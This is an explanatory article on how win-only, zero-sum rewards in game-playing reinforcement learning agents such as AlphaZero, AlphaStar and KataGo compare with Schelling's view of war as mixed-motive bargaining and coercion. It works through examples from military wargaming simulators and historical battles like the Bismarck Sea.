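# Zero-sum win rates versus coercion and bargaining as objectives in war

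## Background: agents trained to win and wars fought for terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) research on games and the study of war describe a side's goal in a conflict differently. A program that learns Go, or StarCraft (a video game in which players build armies and fight), gets a reward for winning, and one player's win is the other's loss. In bargaining theories of war, the two sides use violence to bargain over terms, such as where a border runs or who governs. The fighting normally ends when they agree on terms, and both can end up worse off than before the war. Military researchers have been adapting the game-playing programs to help plan operations, so it matters how well the goal of winning a game fits a war fought over terms.

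### Learning from wins and losses

Reinforcement learning means training a program, called an agent, by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Noughts and crosses is enough to show how it works. The agent gets +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing along the way. It keeps a table with one number for every position, which is its estimate of the reward to come from there. Unfinished positions all start at 0. At its turn the agent looks up the positions it could move to and usually picks the one with the highest number. Now and then it picks at random, because otherwise it would never try the moves that look poor at first and turn out well. After each move (the random ones aside) it shifts its estimate for the earlier position a small part of the way towards its estimate for the later one:

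V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α × [V(later) − V(earlier)]

Here α is a small fraction, say 0.1. If the agent completes a row, the finished game counts +1, and the estimate for the position just before it rises from 0 to 0.1. If the next game takes the same path, that estimate rises to 0.19, and the estimate for the position one move earlier rises from 0 to 0.01. Over many games, the final reward changes the estimates of earlier and earlier positions, back to the opening. Each position's estimate then comes close to the chance of winning from there minus the chance of losing, given how both sides play.

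Go has far too many positions to store the value of each one in a table. Modern agents instead use a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings change during training. The network can estimate the value of positions that have never come up before.

The agent also needs an opponent, and in self-play it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Arthur Samuel used a form of self-play for a draughts program at IBM in the 1950s, and Gerald Tesauro used it for backgammon in the 1990s. In 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which started from the rules of Go and random moves and learned only from games against itself. It then beat, by 100 games to none, the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) explains that AlphaGo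 Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi as well, with the same scores of +1, 0 and −1 as in the example above. Ilya Sutskever, then research director at the AI company OpenAI, told the magazine that self-play is so effective because as soon as the agent discovers something, its opponent uses it too. The opponent is always about as good as the agent, and its only objective is to win.

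### Payoffs

A payoff is a number for how much a side values an outcome, with all its costs counted. Two games can have identical moves and still be different games because the payoffs differ. The American economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), shows this with Sherlock Holmes and his enemy Moriarty, who are on separate trains and out of touch. Each has to choose where to get off. In one version Moriarty wins if they choose the same station and Holmes wins if they don't. With two stations, and 1 point for a win, the payoffs look like this (Holmes's number comes first):

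| | Moriarty gets off at A | Moriarty gets off at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off at A** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Holmes gets off at B** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

The two numbers in each cell add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. (The total could be any number, as long as it is the same in every cell.) If Holmes tosses a coin to decide where to get off, he gets 0 on average whatever Moriarty does, and no other plan guarantees him as much. This is a minimax strategy, one that secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent. Holmes also has good reason not to tell Moriarty where he is getting off, because a truthful message would let Moriarty win.

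Now keep the trains and the stations and change what the two men want. Both need to meet, but A suits Holmes better and B suits Moriarty:

| | Moriarty gets off at A | Moriarty gets off at B |
|---|---|---|
| **Holmes gets off at A** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Holmes gets off at B** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The total is 3 if they meet and 0 if they miss each other. Schelling called this a mixed-motive game, in which the sides' interests partly conflict and partly coincide; AI researchers often call it "general-sum". The minimax strategy does badly here. It has Holmes choose A one time in three, which guarantees him an average of only 2/3, less than the 1 he would get by giving in and meeting Moriarty at B. Holmes can also gain by revealing his plans. If he can let Moriarty know that he is getting off at A and that no reply can reach him, Moriarty's best choice is to get off at A as well, and Holmes gets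 2. An agent that had learned from the first table to hide its plans would miss this opportunity in the second.

### A dispute over a kitchen

The vocabulary of coercion is easiest to learn from a nonviolent dispute. For example, a builder has half finished a kitchen and wants £3,000 for extra work, but the owner refuses to pay.

The builder could let himself in one afternoon and take the new oven. This would be brute force, which means taking or destroying something without needing the adversary's consent. Or he could stop work and stay away until he is paid. This would be coercion, which means getting an adversary to choose to comply by threatening harm that compliance will avert. Unlike brute force, coercion depends on the owner's decision. She has to believe both that the builder will stay away if she doesn't pay and that he will come back if she does.

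Suppose each week of the stoppage costs her £200 in restaurant meals and him £200 in lost earnings. How long each holds out depends partly on resolve, which is how much loss and risk a side will accept for what is in dispute. After three weeks they agree on £2,000. This is a settlement, a set of terms that both prefer to continuing the dispute, but each is £600 worse off than if they had agreed on the same sum on the first day.

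It is hard to say who won. The builder got most of his money and the owner saved £1,000, but they could have had all that without the three weeks. Schelling made a similar point about strikes. He said a successful strike does not have to ruin the employer and may never take place, and he thought something similar could be true of war.

### How the two lines of thought met

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, had its first successes with zero-sum games. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every finite zero-sum game for two players has a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. His 1944 book with Oskar Morgenstern brought the theory to social scientists. According to Zagare and Slantchev's history in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, almost all the early applications to international relations used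 zero-sum games. Their typical example is a 1954 study by O. G. Haywood, who analysed two battles of the Second World War and concluded that the commanders had chosen minimax strategies. Battles suit this kind of analysis because two commanders fighting over the same ground often want opposite things. Even so, scholars of international relations mostly ignored such work.

By 1951 John Nash had extended von Neumann's result to games that are not zero-sum. This change reached the study of conflict later, largely through Schelling's article *The strategy of conflict* (1958) and his book of the same name. Schelling granted that game theory had given good advice on pure conflict, but he found nothing comparable on wars, threats and strikes, where each side also depends on what the other does. He considered completely opposed interests a special case that would arise in a war of extermination and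 hardly anywhere else. He used "winning" to mean gaining by one's own values, whether or not the adversary lost. He came to the subject more as an outsider or critic, as the economist Myerson (2009) puts it, and taught by examples more than by theorems.

The point looks obvious now, and Schelling thought it was obvious then. But in a 1980 preface he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a Marxist economist and former British defence minister. Strachey had known that enemies can share some interests, but he had assumed that those interests could be separated from the conflict. Until he read the book, he had not grasped that shared interests and conflict could belong to one structure.

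AI researchers kept to games that somebody wins because a clear result is easy to turn into a reward. Kania (2017) reports in *AlphaGo and Beyond* that after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, China's People's Liberation Army held high-level seminars on the match. She notes that the Chinese military has usually learned from other countries' wars, but this time its thinking was influenced "not by a war but by a game". One lesson Chinese strategists drew was that a machine could invent better tactics than a human player in something comparable to a wargame, a simulated campaign that officers use to test plans and train. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* connects that lesson to the army's later work on wargames with AI.

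American projects followed the same path. In May 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a program called Gamebreaker. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) describes nine teams using AI to find out what unbalances a video game, with the aim of eventually applying the work to the Defense Department's own war games. DARPA expected that once military simulations were good enough, an "AlphaMosaic" would search them for the best strategies, as AlphaGo had done with Go. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, a US Navy laboratory has also set out to build on the chess and Go results with reinforcement learning for military simulations. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes the wider shift in military wargaming from scripted opponents to agents that adapt through reinforcement learning.

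Britain's Ministry of Defence commissioned one of the more careful studies of whether the methods would transfer. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020) compared wargames, feature by feature, with the games on which AI had done well. By then DeepMind's AlphaStar, which first learned by imitating human games, had risen above 99.8% of ranked human StarCraft players, and OpenAI's agents had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, a team battle game. In both games, as in wargames, players command units on a large map and can see only some of what the enemy is doing. But both games are simply won or lost, while the study found that a wargame may have several aims at once, such as reaching an objective while keeping casualties and costs down, and that the two sides' aims need not mirror each other.

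### What the objective can and cannot represent

Scoring the board game as +1, 0 or −1 makes two assumptions. The first is that every win gets the same score, however much the winner lost along the way. The second is that the opponent's score is always the agent's with the sign reversed, so the two sides can never both prefer one outcome to another. But the builder and the owner both preferred settling for £2,000 on the first day to settling for the same sum three weeks later. The question is therefore which features of war the objective of maximizing the chance of winning cannot represent, and when that matters.

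The difference between training an agent to win and training it to coerce or bargain may sometimes matter very little. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute that uses reinforcement learning to suggest plans to junior commanders, and cites the Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 results as precedents. In its test scenario, a squad of about ten soldiers has orders to destroy an enemy squad of the same size. The agent gets +5 for doing so and −5 if its own squad is wiped out, with smaller amounts for single casualties and for movement. Someone higher up has already decided what the attack is for. The squad leader doesn't have to work out whether it will help bring the enemy's government to terms, so an agent advising the squad leader can mostly leave that question out.

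Agents of this kind have other weaknesses that are easy to mistake for a problem with the objective. The simulator may be poor. In AGAMOTTO's, for example, soldiers cannot take cover inside buildings or call in artillery. Training may also cost too much. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a single AlphaZero training run costs $250,000 or more, and that the StarCraft work cost several million dollars, including the development team. They also warn that agents trained on one set of scenarios tend to do badly on new ones.

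The learning may also go wrong. Corbett's agent trained for almost four hours on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, within the six hours he allows for planning. Its reward levelled off at an average of 7.75 per episode, yet the squad never killed anyone. Corbett thinks training settled too early on a mediocre plan. The plan was probably to move towards the enemy, since a tiny bonus for each step in that direction is the only positive reward on his list that doesn't depend on kills.

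A perfect simulator, with unlimited data and computing time, would remove these weaknesses but not a fault in the objective. In it, Corbett's squad would presumably learn to find its enemy and destroy it. But if the enemy soldiers could surrender, the agent would get nothing for accepting, because the list has rewards for killing and none for accepting a surrender.

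## What a win probability measures and what it leaves out

The agents that learned Go, StarCraft and Dota 2 were all built to win, but only some of them learned from the final result alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the rewards used for the board-game programs. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes those used for AlphaStar, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes those used for OpenAI Five.

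| Agent | Reward for the result | Other rewards during training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | win or loss | none |
| AlphaZero | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss | none |
| AlphaStar | +1 win, 0 draw, −1 loss | extra for following a human player's choice of buildings and units |
| OpenAI Five | 5 for a win | many, such as 6 for destroying a barracks and −2 for losing the courier; minus the other team's average reward |

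AlphaStar's extra rewards were meant to help it explore strategies it would rarely learn by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will lose games when it first tries aircraft, so it would almost never practice enough to use them well. Vinyals and colleagues therefore took strategies from 971,000 recorded human games and, part of the time, gave the agent extra reward for staying close to one of them. They also penalized it for straying from the way humans play. The goal was still to win. Many reinforcement learning systems discount later rewards, which makes a win after ten minutes worth more than a win after thirty. Vinyals and colleagues left the discount out because they wanted the reward to reflect the true goal of winning, so AlphaStar's reward for a win didn't depend on how long the game took.

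OpenAI Five's training reward departed further from the final result. Berner and colleagues wanted the highest possible chance of beating professional players, but a game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes and takes some 20,000 decisions, so the final result gives little evidence about which decisions were good. Team members who knew the game therefore listed things that usually help, such as collecting resources and keeping characters alive, and gave each a numerical value in the reward. The paper reports that these additional signals were important for successful training.

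Each team's final reward is its own reward minus the other team's, which keeps the game zero-sum. If one team destroys a barracks, it gets +6 and the other gets −6. If both teams lose their couriers, each gets −2 minus the other's −2, which is 0. The reward does count losses, but losses that the two teams share equally cancel out.

### From a result to a move

AlphaZero is the simplest case because its forecasts are trained only on the results of games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and a single number v, which forecasts the result. When the game ends, the result z is +1, 0 or −1. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)² for the positions in that game. It also brings the move probabilities closer to the choices made by the search described below. AlphaZero compares each forecast directly with the final result,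 whereas the noughts-and-crosses example moved each estimate towards the estimate for the next position.

Suppose the network meets 100 positions that look alike to it, and the player to move went on to win 70 of those games and lose 30. The forecast with the smallest total squared error is the average result, (70 − 30)/100 = 0.4. In general, as in noughts and crosses:

v ≈ P(win) − P(loss)

In Go, where draws practically never happen, the expected result v is a win probability on a different scale. If p is the chance of winning, v = 2p − 1, so a value of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaGo Zero used the probability of winning, while AlphaZero uses the expected result because chess has draws. In chess, a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. AlphaZero scores them the same because of a choice to value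 a draw halfway between a win and a loss.

The program then has to turn forecasts into a move. It does so by playing out short imaginary continuations, 800 for each move during training. Each continuation starts from the current position and follows moves that look good or that the search has neglected. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule for KataGo, an open-source Go program that builds on AlphaZero's method. At every step the search takes the move with the highest

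V + 1.1 × P × √T / (1 + N)

where V is the average forecast among the continuations that have gone through this move, P is the probability the network gave the move at the outset, N is the number of continuations that have tried it, and T is the number that have tried any move from this position.

Suppose the search has tried nine continuations from the current position. Six began with move A, which has a P of 0.6 and an average forecast of 0.20. Three began with move B, which has a P of 0.4 and an average forecast of 0.30. The rule gives A 0.20 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 3/7, or about 0.48, and B 0.30 + 1.1 × 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.63, so the tenth continuation begins with B. If it reaches a position with a forecast of 0.10, B's average falls to 0.25. As the search goes on, a growing share of its continuations begin with moves whose forecasts stay high. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move it has tried most often.

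AlphaStar and OpenAI Five don't search during a game. Their networks produce actions directly, and the value estimate is used in training. If the estimate was 0.20 before an action and 0.35 after it, the action turned out better than expected, and training makes it more likely next time. Whether the estimate is used in search or in training, a move is good to the extent that it raises the estimate, and AlphaZero's estimate predicts only the result of the game.

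### What self-play secures

In a zero-sum game there is a precise sense in which learning to win by self-play is enough. It comes from von Neumann's 1928 result, the minimax theorem. Take an attacker who can go north or south and a defender who has to place a reserve in one of the two. The attacker's chances of winning are:

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve in the south |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack in the north** | 20% | 80% |
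| **Attack in the south** | 60% | 40% |

An attacker who always goes north can count on only 20%, since the defender may have guessed it, and one who always goes south can count on 40%. By choosing at random, going north one time in four, the attacker wins 50% of the time wherever the reserve is. The defender, by tossing a coin, can hold the attacker to 50% whatever the attacker does. The two guarantees meet at the same number, and the theorem is that they always do. For any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, if x and y are the players' (possibly random) strategies and u(x, y) is the first player's expected payoff,

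max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y)

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the second player can hold the first player to. Their common value is the value of the game.

Now let the payoffs be +1 and −1, and make the game balanced by tossing a coin for sides. The value must then be 0. If one player had a strategy that guaranteed more than 0, the other could use the same strategy, and they cannot both average more than 0 when the payoffs cancel. So in a balanced game a player with a minimax strategy has no expected loss against any opponent, including one who has studied the strategy in advance. It doesn't matter what the opponent wants or whether the opponent is sane. (The strategy may pass up easy wins, though. Holmes, tossing his coin, still only breaks even against a Moriarty who always gets off at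 A.)

OpenAI Five used explicit minimax reasoning only when choosing its characters, called heroes, which Dota 2 teams take turns doing before a game. Its developers wrote a program that chose the hero with the highest win probability, assuming the opponents would respond with the choices that lowered that probability most. In the first game against the world champions, the humans' first choice raised the program's estimate of OpenAI Five's win probability from 52.8% to 65.1%.

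In other cases, the agents must learn a minimax strategy, and self-play creates an incentive to do so. Each agent plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent shares its weaknesses, and it can gain by exploiting them until training removes them. If training settles at a point where neither copy could do better by changing its strategy against the other, the two are in a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium strategies are minimax strategies.

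Self-play may not settle on one strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Vinyals and colleagues note that plain self-play can repeat such cycles indefinitely. Fictitious self-play avoids them by having the agent learn the best reply to an even mixture of all its earlier versions, and that mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. AlphaStar used a variant with more games against the opponents it found harder to beat. In one version, the number of games against an opponent is proportional to (1 − w) raised to some power, where w is the share of games the agent wins against that opponent. If the power is 2, the agent plays an opponent it beats half the time 25 times as often as one it beats nine times in ten. This shifts the aim of training from a good average result towards a good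 worst-case result, as minimax requires.

With neural networks, the guarantee is only approximate. When OpenAI opened its Dota 2 agents to the public for four days, they won 99.4% of 7,257 games, but 29 teams found ways to beat them, winning 42 games in total. The 99.4% is slightly inflated because it counts as wins about 3,100 games that the humans abandoned. AlphaStar played its ranked games anonymously, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that these matches do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. In mixed-motive games, self-play has no comparable guarantee of a good result, no matter how much training is done.

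The guarantee is also only as useful as the score it applies to. "No expected loss" means that the average score, counting a win as +1 and a loss as −1, is not below zero.

### What the score omits

A hypothetical commander has two plans for the same campaign. The first has a 90% chance of victory, would last a month and would kill 400 soldiers. The second has a 91% chance of victory, would last two years, and would kill 40,000 and leave the enemy's cities in ruins. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, as in AlphaZero's games, the first plan is worth 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 and the second 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. An agent that maximizes this number picks the second plan.

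A win probability leaves out the margin of victory, the winner's own losses, the time taken, and the condition of the loser afterwards. Each counts only when it affects the chance of winning. A chess program protects its queen because players without queens tend to lose. OpenAI Five's developers trained a separate forecast of the win probability, and in that first game against the champions it dropped about five minutes in, when the humans killed several of the agents' heroes in quick succession. Once victory is nearly certain, though, an agent rewarded only for winning has almost no reason to spare anything, and it has none if the losses come with the winning move.

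A win probability also treats all defeats alike. In its matches AlphaZero could resign when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5%, and resigning scored −1, the same as playing on and losing. That is sensible for a board game, but a government that gives up early may keep its army and most of its territory. If every defeat scores −1, an agent that is losing should take any gamble that offers a chance of winning. A 2% chance of victory with a 98% chance of ruin is worth −0.96, which is better than the −1 for a certain but mild defeat. Wu mentions a milder form of this behavior among strong human players of strategy games, who prefer simple moves when they are winning and look for complications when they are losing.

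### Go with a term for the score

Go illustrates the effect of leaving out the margin of victory, because each game has a score as well as a winner. Each side counts the points on the board that it occupies or surrounds, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points. A win probability counts a win by half a point the same as a win by fifty. Agents rewarded only for winning therefore tend to give up points when they are ahead if doing so makes the win a little safer. AlphaGo won the first game of its 2017 match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, by half a point, but that margin alone is a poor guide to how close the game was.

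This is a nuisance for people who study Go with a program. They would like to know the best move, and a program that is winning easily may recommend a feeble one. It is awkward in handicap games too, presumably because a player who starts far behind has a low chance of winning whatever it does, so the forecasts barely distinguish good moves from bad. Wu built KataGo with both uses in mind and gave it some reward for points. If x is the final score difference, positive for a win, the program maximizes the expected value of

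u(x) = sign(x) + c_score × f((x − x₀)/b), where f(t) = (2/π) × arctan(t)

The first part, sign(x), is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, b is the width of the board, which is 19 at full size. x₀ is the score difference the network predicts at the start of each search, so the formula rewards doing better than that prediction and penalizes doing worse. The function f flattens out towards +1 and −1, which keeps the program from pursuing a huge but unlikely gain. c_score sets how much points matter compared with winning. Wu started it at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after the first two days of the main training run.

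Suppose KataGo expects to win by 20 points, so x₀ = 20, and has two moves to choose from. The cautious move gives up 14 points and wins by 6 for certain. The ambitious move wins by 20 with a probability of 99% but otherwise loses by 10. (In practice the program works from an estimated spread of final scores, but the arithmetic is easier with two outcomes.)

- With a win-only reward, the cautious move is worth 1 and the ambitious one 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The agent plays the cautious move and gives up the points.
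- With KataGo's reward and c_score = 0.4, the cautious move is worth 1 + 0.4 × f(−14/19), or about 0.84. Winning by 20 is worth exactly 1, because it matches the forecast, and losing by 10 is worth −1 + 0.4 × f(−30/19), or about −1.26. The ambitious move therefore comes to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1.26), or about 0.98, and KataGo plays it.

By the same arithmetic, KataGo would accept up to about a 7% risk of losing to keep those 14 points. Wu set that exchange rate by choosing c_score and the shape of f; the rules of Go don't determine it. A smaller c_score would make the program more cautious. Anyone who adds a second aim to a reward has to set such a rate, even if they don't realize it.

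The extra term is a modest change. It counts the margin but not the length of the game. The total always rises with x, so the narrowest win still beats the narrowest loss, and KataGo cannot represent a victory that wasn't worth having. The game also stays zero-sum. If one player finishes 6 points ahead, the other finishes 6 behind, and their payoffs cancel as long as both start from the same forecast. Counting the margin therefore does not by itself create any outcome that both players would prefer to another.

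KataGo also uses the score in a way that doesn't change its objective. Its network learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If the program loses because it misjudged one corner, it can then learn which corner it was. In two-day test runs, versions without these predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. A network can therefore learn from much more than wins and losses while the program still chooses moves by the chance of winning.

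### Rewards in military simulations

The military systems that build on this work have mostly not copied the win-only reward. A group from Airbus and the German armed forces (Bundeswehr) has been adapting AlphaStar's methods since at least 2021 in ReLeGSim, a simulator where each side commands the companies of a battalion. *Advancing Military Decision Support* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2025) describes how the reward developed. At first, the attacking agent received a small reward for each step towards its target and a small penalty for each step away. It earned a large reward for capturing the target within the time limit, which the developers adjusted for how many of its own units survived.

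That reward already counts more than victory. The reward for a capture depends on casualties, and the deadline gives time some weight. But the adjustment for survivors applies when the attack succeeds. By the group's description, the adjustment gives a failed attack with few losses no more credit than a failed attack with many.

The developers then wanted the agent to carry out a given operational plan so that they could look for weaknesses in it, and they added rewards for keeping to the planned route. The reward function grew to more than 200 lines of code, and parts of it conflicted. An agent rewarded for avoiding losses, for instance, may not press the attack. The added rewards also did not reliably make the agent follow the plan. In the end, Möbius and colleagues blocked every action that departed from the plan and returned to a simpler reward centred on the mission. They still measure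 losses and the length of the operation in each simulated battle, alongside the success rate, so that people can weigh them when comparing plans. The plan's author decides the operation's purpose, and the agent works out how to take the objective.

Black and Darken (2024), in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, used Atlatl, a simple turn-based combat simulation from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Atlatl scores a side on its kills, its losses and its hold on urban areas, and users can easily change these measures. One of Black and Darken's agents contains several ready-made behaviours. At each turn, a separate neural network for each behaviour forecasts the final score, and the agent follows the behaviour with the most promising forecast. This agent did 62.6% better than the best single behaviour. It chooses moves the same way as in Go, but with a forecast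 score instead of a win probability. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, reports that a more ambitious design, in which a commander agent sets goals for subordinate agents, brought no improvement in initial tests.

*On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) presents an older example that also counts losses, a battle called TigerClaw built in StarCraft II. Instead of the game's own scoring, the agent received +10 for getting its forces across a dry riverbed and −10 for retreating. It also received +10 for each enemy unit it destroyed and −10 for each unit it lost, so a one-for-one trade scored zero.

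These systems count more than AlphaZero does, but they lose some of the appeal of its objective, because the minimax guarantee depends on facing an opponent who keeps looking for the best reply. TigerClaw's enemy follows a fixed script. Atlatl's forecasts assume that the enemy will keep following one particular model. When the German group tests a plan, the agent's opponent sticks strictly to its own plan. A high score in any of these set-ups therefore measures performance only against that particular opponent.

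A small benchmark shows how much a plan's win rate can depend on the opponent's replies. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) generates military plans for 50 invented scenarios, including a naval interdiction and a humanitarian evacuation. Without training an agent, it scores plans for Blue, the friendly side, against replies from Red, the adversary. Blue won 92% of the time in a simple combat model when Red had one randomly generated reply, and the same plans won 82% when Red could generate eight replies and use the one with the highest score. The scenarios are artificial, so the figures themselves are of little use for real planning.

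The benchmark also has the most explicit allowance for cost of the systems here. It gives each plan a quality score

q = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

Suppose effectiveness, cost and risk each run from 0 to 1. A plan with effectiveness 0.8, cost 0.5 and risk 0.5 scores 0.15. A plan with effectiveness 0.6, cost 0.1 and risk 0.1 scores 0.25. A pure win probability could rank the less effective plan higher only if cost and risk also lowered the chance of winning.

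To compare the two sides, Vidra and colleagues calculate Blue's advantage as (q_Blue − q_Red + 2)/4, where q is the score of each side's plan. If both plans score 0.4, the advantage is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if both become so costly and dangerous that they score −0.4. Red's advantage, calculated the same way, is always 1 minus Blue's, so the comparison is zero-sum even though the plan scores are not. As with the couriers in Dota 2, each side's costs enter the calculation, but equal losses cancel out.

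## Whether war is a zero-sum contest

Letting equal losses cancel out does no harm if war is zero-sum. Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, argued that war is almost never zero-sum. He was answering another economist, Frederic Scherer, who could not see why a country planning its defence should weigh the enemy's costs against its own. Schelling tried to defend this practice but found that he could do so properly only for zero-sum contests.

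### Schelling's premises

War destroys things neither side gets back. If an army captures a bridge, one side loses it and the other gains it, but if the army blows the bridge up, nobody has it. Likewise, when people are killed, their side loses them and the other side does not gain them. Some outcomes of a war are therefore worse for both sides than others, which cannot happen in a zero-sum game.

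Scherer had suggested that the rule would hold if the enemy's military budget were fixed. Schelling replied that war hurts whether budgets are fixed or not, and he listed less obvious ways for both sides to lose. War can leave both sides weaker against other countries. It can set precedents, such as the use of gas, that make the next war worse. The monarchs who went to war in 1914 destroyed most of the political system that suited them.

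He also pointed to familiar strategic concepts, arguing that deterrence, surrender and most strategies for limited war make no sense if payoffs are strictly opposed. An army surrenders because it prefers captivity to fighting on. If payoffs were strictly opposed, its enemy would prefer that it fight on and would refuse the surrender. Two sides also could not both benefit from sparing each other's cities, and no threat could hurt both sides if carried out.

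The argument from surrender is harder to rebut than the argument from destruction. A ruthless government may not care how many of its people die. But if it accepts surrenders because they save it trouble, then it and its enemy both prefer at least one outcome to more fighting.

Schelling allowed that war could be zero-sum in the exceptional case where every outcome between two extremes has become practically unattainable. He added that if the sides obstinately believed war was zero-sum, they could fight as if it were. Two agents trained on a zero-sum score would similarly act as if there were nothing to agree on, even if their governments could have found much to agree on.

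### A test for opposed payoffs

Adding up the two sides' payoffs takes some care because the units are arbitrary, rather like degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all of one side's payoffs by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes none of its choices. A game therefore counts as zero-sum if some rescaling makes the payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome. In symbols, there must be a positive number k and a constant c such that, for every outcome o,

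u_A(o) + k × u_B(o) = c

Here is an invented war with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff | B's payoff × 10 | A's payoff + rescaled B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 50 | −5 | −50 | 0 |
| B wins | −50 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Both ruined | −100 | −20 | −200 | −300 |

Without the last row, the original payoffs add up to 45 if A wins and −45 if B wins. Multiplying B's payoffs by 10 brings both totals to 0, which makes the contest zero-sum. When there are only two outcomes and the sides disagree about which is better, some multiplier always makes the two totals equal, which is equivalent to zero-sum. This is why Schelling's exception is a war with only two outcomes left.

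The total for ruin, in the third row, is −300. The first two rows require k to be 10, so k cannot be adjusted to bring this total to 0. B would instead have to value ruin at +10, twice as much as its own victory. No rescaling can make a game zero-sum if both sides prefer the same one of two outcomes.

Chicken, a game that theorists of nuclear deterrence used to describe Cold War crises, fails for the same reason. Zagare and Slantchev rank its outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for each state. If one state gives way, the ranks are 4 and 2. If both do, they are 3 and 3. If neither does, there is a conflict, and the ranks are 1 and 1. Someone who looked only at the first three outcomes could take the game for a zero-sum one, since the ranks add up to 6 each time. (Ranks aren't measured values, so the sums prove nothing by themselves, but both states put conflict last, and that settles it.)

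### Mutual ruin scored as a draw

An agent that scores games as +1, 0 or −1 needs a score for mutual ruin. The obvious choice is 0, a draw, because neither side has won. Zero-sum scoring allows little else, since the two sides' scores must add up to zero, and in a symmetric game that means both get 0.

Suppose an agent scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. If it fights on, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. Fighting on is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and ruining both sides counts as a draw, worth 0, so the agent chooses ruin. It does the same whenever its chance of winning is below 50%. With the payoffs in the table, A would get an average of −10 from fighting on and −100 from ruin. Even certain defeat, at −50, would be better for A than ruin.

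An agent that is ahead can also choose badly. For example, it might have to choose between a cautious plan with a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of defeat, which it values at 0.2, and a reckless plan with a 30% chance of victory and a 70% chance of ruin, which it values at 0.3. It picks the reckless plan, even though by A's own payoffs the cautious plan is worth 10 and the reckless one −55.

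A designer could score ruin as a loss for both sides. The agent would then reject the reckless plan, but it would treat ruin as no worse than defeat. If victory is +1 and defeat is −1, ruin has to be −2 for A and −4 for B to match the table. These scores describe the war correctly, but they make the game mixed-motive, so the minimax guarantee no longer applies.

### Battles that fit the model

A war may still contain zero-sum contests. Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) began from American military doctrine, which told a commander to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was able to do. The doctrine was deliberately conservative and, much like minimax reasoning, set aside guesses about the enemy's intentions.

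One of Haywood's two battles took place in the Bismarck Sea, off New Guinea. In early 1943 a Japanese convoy had to carry troops from Rabaul to Lae, passing either north or south of the island of New Britain. The voyage took three days by either route. The American air commander could concentrate his aircraft on one route and would lose a day if he chose the wrong one. In the north, bad weather would hide the ships for the first day. The payoffs, as Bainbridge (2016), in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea*, works them out, are days of bombing:

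| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft in the north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Aircraft in the south** | 1 | 3 |

The Americans could count on at least two days of bombing if they went north, and the Japanese could limit the bombing to two days by doing the same. Both went north, and the Japanese lost all their transports and half of their escort ships.

The zero-sum model fits because the Americans wanted as many days of bombing as possible and the Japanese as few. Each commander already had his mission, and neither was deciding whether Lae was worth a convoy. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence* reports that facts revealed long afterwards bear on the core of Haywood's analysis. Going by the title, these facts concern what the commanders knew. They could change the explanation of why the commanders went north, but they would not give the two sides a common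 interest in the number of days of bombing.

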